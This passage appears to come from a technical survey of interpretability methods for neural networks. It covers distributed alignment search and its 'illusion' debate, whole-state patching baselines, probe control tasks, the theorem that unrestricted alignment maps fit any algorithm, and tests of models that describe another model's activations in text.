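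The researchers trained one DAS direction on that MLP's activations and another on the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, swapping between prompts that differed only in the order of the names. Their main score, the ratio $\Delta/m_0$ from the neuron experiments, is the share of the model's lead for the right name that the swap removes. The second column gives the share of swaps after which the model chose the wrong name, as intended.

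| What the swap replaces | Share of the lead removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The disconnected part is easy to find in the MLP because the layer has 3,072 activations but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on anything later. The learned direction had a large component in those dimensions, and removing that component eliminated most of the direction's effect. Replacing the whole MLP state, which includes the learned direction, even slightly increased the model's confidence in the right name.

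The residual-stream direction, by contrast, kept most of its effect after removal of the part that doesn't affect the later heads. Its cosine similarity with the direction that most strongly affects which name those heads select was 0.78, against about 0.03 for random directions. The heads in layers 7 and 8 wrote to it.

These comparisons suggest several checks for any learned direction:

- Remove the disconnected part and see whether the effect survives.
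- Compare how well the connected and disconnected parts separate the two kinds of input. In the MLP, the disconnected part separated them much better.
- Replace the whole state of the component and compare the effects.
- Find out which earlier parts write to the direction and which later parts respond to it.

Makelov and colleagues also recommend learning the subspace in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers pass on at a token position has to go through it, while information can bypass an MLP.

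Using more dimensions does not solve the problem. Swapping a 100-dimensional MLP subspace removed 62% of the lead, but when the researchers split each of its directions into a connected and a disconnected part and swapped the parts separately, they removed only 17%. In the residual stream, swapping removed 190% of the lead before the split and 200% after it.

In the most informative experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on the activations of an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This had an even stronger effect than the direction in the trained MLP. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so the effect seems to depend on the layer's position between parts of the network that exchange the signal. If so, similar directions probably exist in many MLPs that play no part in a task.

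### Whether the direction is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), including several developers of DAS, accept in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that such directions exist, but object to calling them illusions. One reason is that the main check can reject a genuine direction. In the toy network, the third unit's direction is (0, 0, 1), with a connected part of (0, 0.4, 0.2) and a disconnected part of (0, −0.4, 0.8). Putting only the connected part into the swap formula gives an output of 1.4 instead of 3, so the supposedly genuine direction keeps only 20% of its effect.

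This result depends on not rescaling the connected part, which is shorter than the length of 1 that the formula assumes. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code does rescale it. Rescaling removes their objection, although they expect it to strengthen the objection. The rescaled swap gives the state (1, 0.8, 1.4) and the full output of 3. But the illusory direction then passes the check too, because the connected parts of both directions point along (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the genuine one. The check therefore can't distinguish the two in the toy network, with or without rescaling. It is more likely to work in GPT-2, where the connected part can point in many directions rather than one.

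According to Wu and colleagues, the difficulty arises because training doesn't force the directions in which a network's states vary on real inputs to be perpendicular to the directions that don't affect later layers. Even a faithful representation will therefore usually have a disconnected part.

Makelov and colleagues concede a related point about their own example. The toy network can be rewritten with three new units, one for each of these directions:

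$$d_1 = \frac{(1, 1, 0)}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad d_2 = \frac{(-1, 1, -2)}{\sqrt{6}} \qquad d_3 = \frac{(-1, 1, 1)}{\sqrt{3}}$$

The rewritten network computes the same outputs, but now $d_1$, the illusory direction, carries the input to the output. $d_2$ is disconnected, $d_3$ is dormant, and the old third unit is a combination of those two. The choice of units determines which direction looks genuine. Wu and colleagues conclude that a network can have several correct explanations that these interventions can't distinguish.

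Makelov and colleagues reply that a similar rewriting in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream. They consider this less natural, because attention heads and MLPs seem to do different jobs. They acknowledge that the MLP might instead contain two real signals that cancel out, but find this unlikely, because the same would have to be true of nearly every MLP between two communicating parts, and because random weights give the same result.

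Wu and colleagues also question how much the GPT-2 experiment found. The MLP direction changed the answer in only 4.2% of cases, on a task the model gets right 91.6% of the time, and they would call that a failure to find anything. The share of the lead removed can also exaggerate the effect. If a swap lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half of the lead, but the model behaves the same. Makelov and colleagues defend their score by noting that several parts usually contribute to one signal, so three parts with an effect of this size could together change the answer.

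When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, IIA was again about 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream. Both teams agree that the MLP isn't where GPT-2 represents the order of the names. IIA would have led a researcher to that conclusion immediately, but relying on the model's confidence could have misled them.

The reply is most persuasive about a second experiment, which involved facts. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, for example to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only needs to produce one particular answer, so its success is weak evidence about how the model stores facts.

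One way to avoid the problem is to choose subspaces without rewarding their effect on the output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides the state into parts that share as little information as possible. The argument is that such parts can vary almost independently on ordinary text, so swapping one should seldom create the kind of unnatural state Grant and colleagues describe.

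### Why a part can have more effect than the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare every learned direction with whole-state patching, which copies the entire state at the same place and involves no training. In GPT-2's residual stream, the learned direction removed 140.7% of the lead, while replacing the whole state, which contains that direction, removed 123.6%. They explain how a direction can have a larger effect than the state that contains it.

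They measure the output by the log odds of the source input's answer over the base input's answer. Let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ be the difference between the two states, and let $w$ be the gradient of the log odds with respect to the state. For small changes, copying the whole state changes the log odds by about $w \cdot \Delta$. A swap along a direction $d$ of length 1 adds $(d \cdot \Delta)\,d$ to the state, so its effect is about $(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$. If $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are perpendicular directions that together span the whole space, then

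$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} (w \cdot d_j)(d_j \cdot \Delta) = w \cdot \Delta.$$

The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the other parts is in the opposite direction.

In two dimensions, suppose $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. Copying the whole state has an effect of 1. A swap along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, and a swap along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207. The first swap also moves the state by 0.354 along the second coordinate, on which the two inputs don't differ, and the second swap moves it back by the same amount. The first swap alone has an extra effect of 0.207 because it leaves out the second swap, which would bring the total back to 1.

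If $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $\Delta$ and is below 90 degrees, the largest possible effect of a single direction, relative to the whole, is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right).$$

The ratio is 1.207 at 45 degrees and 2.08 in the toy network, where the angle is about 72 degrees. The formula is exact because the network is linear. A suitable direction would raise the base input's output from 1 to 5.2, even though the source input's output is only 3. Optimizing for ever larger outputs would select that direction over the third unit.

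### The training objective decides how far the output moves

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the last layer's state at the final token, which they call the readout. The prediction depends on the input only through this state, so copying all of it from a source input has exactly the same effect, which they call $T$, as replacing the whole input with the source. A learned direction with an effect above $T$ moves the output further than the source input does.

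They trained DAS from the same random starting points with different objectives:

| Training objective | What it aims for | Median effect at the readout |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | The highest possible probability for the source input's answer | 1.64 to 3.00 $T$, depending on the model |
| CDAS | The same next-token probabilities as on the source input | 0.91 to 1.06 $T$, depending on the model |
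| Squared error | A change of exactly $T$ in the log odds | Within 3.0% of $T$ |

Cross-entropy reaches its minimum only when the answer has a probability of 1. The model rarely assigns that probability, even on the source input, so training keeps rewarding a larger effect. DAS with cross-entropy exceeded $T$ in 1,096 of the 1,124 combinations of model and task in which some direction clearly could. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between the two vectors was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives a maximum of about 3.3 $T$. Predictions made from the angle before any training were typically within 2% to 6% of the largest effect the researchers could find.

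DAS still exceeded $T$ on new examples that resembled the training data. On test prompts from RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about things such as cities, it did so in 223 of the 224 cases where exceeding $T$ was possible. DAS often stopped exceeding $T$ when the test sentences had a different construction, but with those sentences it was often impossible to exceed $T$.

Inside the network, copying the whole state at one token usually has less effect than $T$, because information also travels through other tokens. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore measured this effect separately at 18,221 places in six small models. DAS had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state did at 16,489 of them. In one movie review, copying the whole state at the verb "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B had an effect of 0.09 $T$, while copying only the DAS direction there had an effect of 0.86 $T$.

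Much of this excess depended on attention. Swapping the subspace can make the last token attend more to the edited token than copying the whole state would. Freezing the attention weights at their values from the base run removed 58% of the total excess, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect under the same restriction.

Changing the objective also helped inside the network, but only when the target was the effect of whole-state patching at the same location. The direction trained on that target ended up close to that effect. A direction trained to match $T$ still overshot whole-state patching by a median of 0.09 $T$, almost as much as with cross-entropy (0.11 $T$). Since the network, the data and the form of the loss were the same for both targets, the excess came mainly from the choice of target.

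### What the CausalGym ranking measured

These results change how to interpret *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), which compared seven ways of finding a direction on 29 grammatical tasks. In one task, the model continues "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". A good direction for grammatical number should reverse the model's preference when researchers swap its value between the two sentences. The score is the resulting change in log odds, taken at the best position in each layer and averaged over the layers.

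Arora and colleagues suspected that DAS might do well simply because it is the only one of the seven methods trained on the output. They therefore added control tasks with arbitrary answers, such as "dog" for singular subjects and "give" for plural ones. Selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on the control. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, gave these averages:

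| Method | Score | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between class averages | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| k-means clustering | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS has by far the highest score, but the probe is more selective. DAS also found directions with an effect in an untrained model, as Geiger and colleagues had found in their random networks.

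CausalGym included whole-state patching as a baseline. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the published scores with this baseline and found that the median DAS score was two to three times as high in every model. They also found that the released code passes the token positions of the base and source inputs in the wrong order, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. With this bug fixed, probes and class averages rose to about the level of whole-state patching on those tasks, so the bug accounted for part of the published gap between them and DAS. DAS still exceeded whole-state patching on all 19 tasks in the five models they re-ran.

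They then measured whole-state patching at the places where DAS did best. It had about the same effect there as at its own best places, so DAS had not found better places to intervene. Nearly all of DAS's lead came from exceeding the effect that whole-state patching could produce at the same places. The benchmark's conclusions about where information travels held up better. In one of its case studies, on how "no" allows "any" later in a sentence, whole-state patching also showed the path that Arora and colleagues had described. But DAS kept showing an effect at the word "no" in later layers, where copying the whole state did almost nothing.

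IIA measures only whether the answer changes, so it can miss these differences. At 317 of the 1,103 readouts where DAS clearly exceeded $T$, both DAS and whole-state patching got every test pair right. In many other cases DAS had the higher IIA, which readers could easily mistake for a sign of a better explanation.

### Reporting a learned effect beside the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check for any learned direction with effect $e$:

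1. Measure $G^*$, the effect of whole-state patching at the same place. Some information has an effect only in combination with another part of the sentence, so $G^*$ also allows for swapping one other region of the same layer and counting what the place adds.
2. Report $e/G^*$ with its uncertainty. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective.
3. If $e$ is clearly above zero but $G^*$ is not, don't treat $e$ as evidence that the network uses that place.

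They also recommend measuring $e$ again with attention frozen. The check needs at most five runs with a swap per test pair. Applied to the movie review, "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", it gives:

| Place | $e$ | $G^*$ | $e/G^*$ | Share of $e$ lost with frozen attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 $T$ | 0.50 $T$ | 0.62 | 3% |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 $T$ | 0.54 $T$ | 0.97 | 17% |
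| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 $T$ | 0.10 $T$ | 8.5 | 89% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 $T$ | about 0 | – | 88% |
| Readout | 2.98 $T$ | 1 $T$ | 2.98 | 0% |

The DAS effects alone would make "cherished" look more important than "sweet", but patching the whole state at these layers has a larger effect at "sweet".

Some recent studies already use similar reference points. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) uses whole-state patching to choose a token position before training DAS there. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports only how far the effect of swapping a learned subspace exceeds two baselines: the effect of swapping a random subspace, and the effect a swap can have without capturing the mechanism. These baselines are useful, but they don't show how much of the effect the network itself would produce at that location.

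The check measures only the size of an effect, so it can't show whether the direction has the right meaning. It would flag the MLP direction in GPT-2, since copying the whole MLP state had the opposite effect. But it would also flag the residual-stream direction, which passed all of Makelov and colleagues' other tests. And it would miss the illusory direction in the toy network, because that direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state.

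$G^*$ can also be too low. It misses information that has an effect only when three or more regions change together. If a state contains two real signals that cancel out, it measures only their sum. The first-order theory is less accurate inside the network, where DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at thousands of places, mostly through attention. The comparison with whole-state patching uses measured effects, so it doesn't rely on that theory.

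Whole-state patching is also the wrong target when an explanation concerns only one of several differences between two inputs. Some tests in RAVEL require one attribute of a city to change while its other attributes stay the same. Copying the whole state changes the other attributes too, so it fails these tests even where the network represents the attribute being tested.

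## How flexible mappings can fit any explanation to any model

Even though DAS searches only for directions and subspaces, it can change the output for the wrong reason. A network might store a concept in a more complicated form that only a more flexible method could find. But a flexible enough method can also perform the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. Researchers first ran into this problem with probes, the small classifiers that read a concept from a network's activations.

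### When a probe learns the task itself

Suppose a probe predicts a word's part of speech from a language model's activations. If the activations identify the word, a powerful probe can memorise the usual answer for each word. Its accuracy will be high even if the model has computed nothing about grammar.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can memorise. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "cat" might always count as a verb. ELMo, the language model they studied, could not have learned these tags, so a probe could get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. As in CausalGym, selectivity is the real-task score minus the control score.

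| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gained only 0.1 points on the real task but memorised far more of the random tags. However, when the task was to find which other word in the sentence each word depends on, probes with hidden layers, even after Hewitt and Liang tuned them for selectivity, were more accurate than linear probes. The simplest probes therefore seem unable to extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure.

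The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be higher on the first layer just because individual words are easier to recognise there, not because the layer represents parts of speech any better.

Control tasks also have weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in a control task, so the best strategy for the control is pure memorisation. Low selectivity therefore shows only that a probe could have memorised the real answers. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74% on the control and 94% on the real task. These scores made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although another experiment there had pointed to the opposite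 conclusion. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to transmit the correct labels with the probe's help, so that a complicated probe adds to the count.

Researchers still use control tasks, often designed to rule out a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

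### Matching an algorithm to a network

Interchange interventions seemed to avoid the problem with probes because they test what the network does, not just what a classifier can read from it. They are the main tool of causal abstraction, a theory of what it means for a simple algorithm to explain a network. The algorithm consists of named variables and rules for calculating them, and it explains the network if changing a variable has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change in the network.

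An alignment map defines which change corresponds. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, treat it as an invertible function $\phi$ that rewrites a layer's state $h$ as another list of numbers of the same length. The researcher assigns some of these numbers to each variable and leaves the rest unassigned. To give a variable its value from a source input, they rewrite the base state $h_b$ and the source state $h_s$, copy the variable's numbers from source to base, and convert the result back:

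$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_b)\text{ with the variable's numbers from }\phi(h_s)\big)$$

This procedure swaps neurons if $\phi$ leaves the state unchanged, and swaps a subspace if $\phi$ is a rotation, as in DAS. The definition of causal abstraction allows $\phi$ to be any invertible function, however complicated.

### Why a perfect map always exists

Sutter and colleagues proved that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, every algorithm that solves a task explains every network that solves it. The theorem rests on five assumptions:

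- It is possible to list all the inputs one by one, as with texts and digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different states, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some state that leads to it.
- The network has room for all the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

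Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights satisfy the second assumption with probability 1. The third can fail in some language models, though it seems to hold well enough in practice.

The proof is easiest to see with a list of two numbers, the first for the algorithm's variable and the second unassigned. Since every input has its own state, we can number the inputs and choose $\phi$ so that input 7 becomes (7, 7) and input 12 becomes (12, 12). Copying the variable from input 12 into input 7 gives (12, 7). No input produces this pair, so we can choose which state $\phi^{-1}$ converts it into. The pair identifies both inputs, which is enough to work out the algorithm's answer, so we choose an unused state that makes the network give that answer. With 100 inputs there are 9,900 such pairs, and after we have done this for all of them, every swap succeeds.

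The map is in effect a lookup table that already contains the algorithm's answers. The network only computes the output from the chosen state.

Checking that the edited states look natural would not rule out such a map. If input 30 already leads to the required answer, a tiny change to its state will normally leave the answer the same, so $\phi^{-1}$ can use a state almost identical to a natural one. Checking the algorithm's intermediate variables would not rule out the map either. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) warns that IIA can be perfect even when those variables are wrong, but the map in the proof gets them right too.

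### Perfect scores on random language models

A perfect map might exist but be too hard to learn, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. Their non-linear maps were neural networks that can also run in reverse, and they trained them the same way as DAS. For language models, they used the task from the GPT-2 experiments, in which the model has to name the person who receives something. The proposed algorithm uses a single variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned, then outputs the other person's name.

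The tests used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With random weights, models of every size reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The two smallest models never learned the task, but the algorithm could still be aligned to them after training, with lower accuracy than before training.

These networks violate the theorem's last assumption because they get the answers wrong. The proof needs that assumption for runs in which nothing changes, because the network must then produce the correct answer itself. When a swap combines two different inputs, the map can supply the answer.

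As training proceeded, simpler maps became sufficient. The largest model began to learn the task around step 3,000. An eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training, so its score did not indicate whether the model could do the task. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. A linear map came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and its score roughly followed the model's accuracy. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

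Sutter and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a simpler task from Geiger and colleagues, in which a small network compares two pairs of objects. With linear maps, IIA was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network kept the result of each comparison. This difference disappeared with a non-linear map, and the most complex map scored over 80% on a random network.

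Even the non-linear map failed to fit the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, which Geiger and colleagues had also rejected. IIA stayed at about 50%. But when the researchers cut the training set from 1.28 million examples to 1,000, the map scored over 99% on those 1,000. The map was probably too small to memorise the full set, so its failure doesn't show that the network lacks the information.

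### Many explanations of one small network

Conflicting explanations can also arise without a learned map. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found thousands of them for a single network using only its own neurons. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A", which always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps.

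The network is small enough to search all its circuits, which are subsets of its neurons and connections. The researchers ran each circuit on its own, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that could stand for the intermediate steps. They found 159 matches with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm, so IIA could not show which algorithm the network used or where in the network it was. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes a similar point about causal abstraction in general, that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents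 each variable.

The ambiguity grew with network size. Increasing the hidden layers from two to five neurons each raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one explanation in the second kind of search, and none did in the first. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

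These totals count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, though the difference in location may not matter to someone who only wants to know the algorithm. The networks are also tiny. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but an exhaustive search of a language model is impossible.

In these experiments, more than one explanation remained even after selecting for simplicity. Méloux and colleagues suggest that having several explanations may be acceptable if they only have to predict or control behaviour. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. The comparison is weaker when researchers have tested two explanations on only a few inputs, because the explanations may give different predictions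 for other inputs.

### Limiting the map

The proof does not work if only linear maps are allowed. A rotation of a $d$-dimensional state has $d(d-1)/2$ adjustable parameters, too few to store a separate answer for every possible pair of inputs. But a rotation can still fit a small set of examples, as in the wide random networks where DAS raised IIA.

Requiring a linear map may rule out a correct explanation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols in a clearly non-linear form. It also reports that nobody had yet found a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained language model. Linear maps are therefore a sensible default for language models, but a test that assumes linearity can't establish it. Linear maps also don't solve the problem that Méloux and colleagues found, since swapping a network's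 own neurons is already a special case of a linear map.

Another option is to allow complex maps but penalise them, as with probes. Arora and colleagues took a similar approach by giving DAS control tasks with arbitrary answers. The Pythia results suggest comparing the trained model with one that has random weights. If a one-layer map works on the trained model but not on the random one, the score depends on something the model learned. However, Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map, and researchers debating probes never settled this either. The explanation also has to be simple. As *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) observes, any circuit is a perfectly faithful interpretation of itself, but not a useful one.

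### Testing the map on new inputs

A lookup table built from training examples should fail on inputs it doesn't contain. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low. The choice of new inputs matters, because the perfect scores on random Pythia models also came from held-out examples. Those examples weren't split from the training set by name, so the map could rely on names it had already seen.

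The theorem covers all possible inputs, so a map that also works on the new names must exist. Held-out tests are still useful because training on limited data is unlikely to find that map. A failed test is ambiguous, though, because an overly flexible map can overfit even when the explanation is correct.

### Finding where an explanation holds

An intermediate IIA, such as 78%, could mean that an explanation is roughly right everywhere or exactly right on some inputs and wrong on others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) separate these cases in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They link two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted outputs, then search for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

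They first tried this on a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to compute $(o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3$ ("$o_1$ and $o_2$, or else $o_3$"). They used DAS to find a place in layer 7 that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. In the main group of linked inputs, $o_1 \wedge o_2$ was nearly always false, so the answer was just $o_3$, which suggested that the place held only $o_3$. The IIA is consistent with this, because a place that holds only $o_3$ would give the predicted answer for 81% of random pairs if each of $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ is true half the time. Repeating the analysis on $o_1 \wedge o_2$ recovered the remaining steps.

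Their second test used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. The prompt describes ten people who each fill a container with a drink and then asks about one of them. The proposed explanation is that the model finds the person's position in the list and uses it to look up the answer. Only 24% of input pairs had a link. The explanation worked well for the first three positions and the last, but poorly for the six in between. A classifier using SAE features picked out a set of inputs with an IIA of 98%.

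A high score within a group can also be trivial. In the third test, Li and colleagues looked for a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that holds the language spoken in a city. Its IIA was 14.3% overall but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking cities. If two cities have the same language, the explanation predicts that swapping the subspace's values between them changes nothing, so a subspace with no effect would also pass. Only swaps between cities with different languages can show that the subspace holds the language, and most of those failed.

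The method is useful once researchers have limited the map, but it does not solve the problem the theorem describes. An unrestricted map could still link every pair of inputs and make any explanation seem to hold everywhere. The Gemma test avoided this problem because it copied the whole state and used no learned map.

### Stating the assumptions

If a result depends on an assumption about how networks store information, researchers can at least state that assumption. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that papers that make causal claims should list their identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence singles out the claimed cause. Activation patching, for example, assumes that the patch doesn't switch on a dormant pathway. DAS assumes that training finds a real alignment instead of an artefact.

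They propose that each paper say whether its claim is causal, name the strategy that supports the claim, list the assumptions, give a way to test each main assumption, and explain what would change if that assumption were false. Economists already follow a similar convention. A study that uses alignment maps would list the assumption that the network stores the variable linearly, and a comparison with non-linear maps would show how much depends on that assumption.

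None of the ten interpretability papers that Lin and Liu examined had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five of the ten treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating the score from the assumptions behind the claim. One person coded the papers, and Lin and Liu chose them deliberately, so these numbers don't show how common the problem is. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such sections, but the coders saw only abstracts and basic details, which were unlikely to show one.

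Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, coded 186 claims from 50 papers and found that readers could take roughly half of them to mean more than the evidence supported. They recommend that researchers also describe an explanation's equivalence class, which is the set of explanations that fit the available evidence equally well. The evidence establishes only what all of these explanations have in common. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, researchers cannot determine which of them a feature represents without further assumptions or more varied data.

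With unrestricted maps, the theorem puts every algorithm that solves the task into one equivalence class, so a perfect IIA is not evidence for any one of them over the others. Limiting the maps can make the class smaller, but in the XOR network it still contained both candidate algorithms. How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may only require finding the subspace shared by a group of related concepts, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires separating the individual concepts within it.

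## Testing free-text descriptions of a whole internal state

A language model can also map an internal state to an explanation. It receives an activation vector from another model, the target model, and describes the vector in ordinary English or answers questions about it. Researchers don't have to pick a unit or a hypothesis in advance, and a description can be as specific as "the model plans to end the line with 'rabbit'". But a language model is far more flexible than the eight-layer maps that fitted an algorithm to random networks. It has its own knowledge of the world and can often infer what a text said from a few clues. A correct description may therefore reveal nothing about the target model.

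### How one model describes another's state

Patchscopes is the simplest method. It needs no training if the describer, the model that writes the description, is a copy of the target. A researcher runs the target on a sentence about paella and records the activation at one token. The researcher then gives the describer a prompt such as "The country of origin for x", replaces the describer's activation at "x" with the recorded one, and lets it continue the text. If it writes "Spain", the researcher concludes that the recorded activation encodes the country.

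Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains the describer first. Its training data, LatentQA, pairs activations with questions and correct answers. The answers are based on an instruction in the target's prompt, such as "construct a paradox about quantum mechanics." Karvonen and colleagues extended this approach in *Activation Oracles* (2025), using about a million training examples that also included answering yes-or-no questions and predicting nearby text. Newer oracles take in more of the target's state. The one in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) receives activations from every layer of Qwen3.6-27B, for up to 2,048 tokens of text.

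A natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns without any questions or correct answers about activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models:

1. Claude summarises many passages of text. One copy of the target, the describer, learns to write the summary from the activation at the end of the passage. Another copy, the reconstructor, learns to produce the activation from the summary.
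2. The describer receives a new activation $h$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes four or five short snippets.
3. The reconstructor turns the snippets into a vector $\hat h$ without access to $h$.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the describer for text that brings $\hat h$ close to $h$, and the reconstructor learns to get closer.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

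where $\bar h$ is the average activation. It is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average. The NLAs scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the first step and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026) presents a new version of the natural language autoencoder. Its describer receives activations from 28 layers at one token, plus a weighted average of activations from earlier tokens.

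### Right answers without the activation

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked whether describers reveal anything that a researcher couldn't learn by prompting. They first used an existing test of six kinds of fact, such as the country a dish comes from, the sport an athlete plays and the company behind a product. The target reads a text that mentions the dish or athlete, and the describer answers a question from the target's activations. As a baseline, they gave the same model the text and the question but no activations. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens.

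| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT, from activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes, from activations | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Using the text alone matched or beat both methods, so a high score on this test isn't evidence that a describer has found anything beyond the input. Patchscopes did worst even though it had one attempt per layer of the describer and needed only one to be right.

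A describer could do well by recovering the text from the activations and then answering as any reader would. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations, then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary Llama model. The Llama model's average score was again 0.64. LIT may work differently, but its score doesn't rule out that it also recovers the text and answers from it.

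Beating a text-only baseline is therefore a minimum requirement. It shows that the describer supplied information the baseline didn't, though that information could come from the describer's own knowledge. The baseline can also be too weak. Here, the 20-token limit penalised the text-only model for long answers.

### Facts that only one model knows

Li and colleagues tested whether the answers reflect the target's knowledge or the describer's by training the target on facts that the describer had never been trained on. They invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music, and fine-tuned the target on about 36,000 biographies and interviews. They then gave the target the text "My name is" followed by one of the names, and had the describer complete phrases about that person, such as one beginning "The country of origin for".

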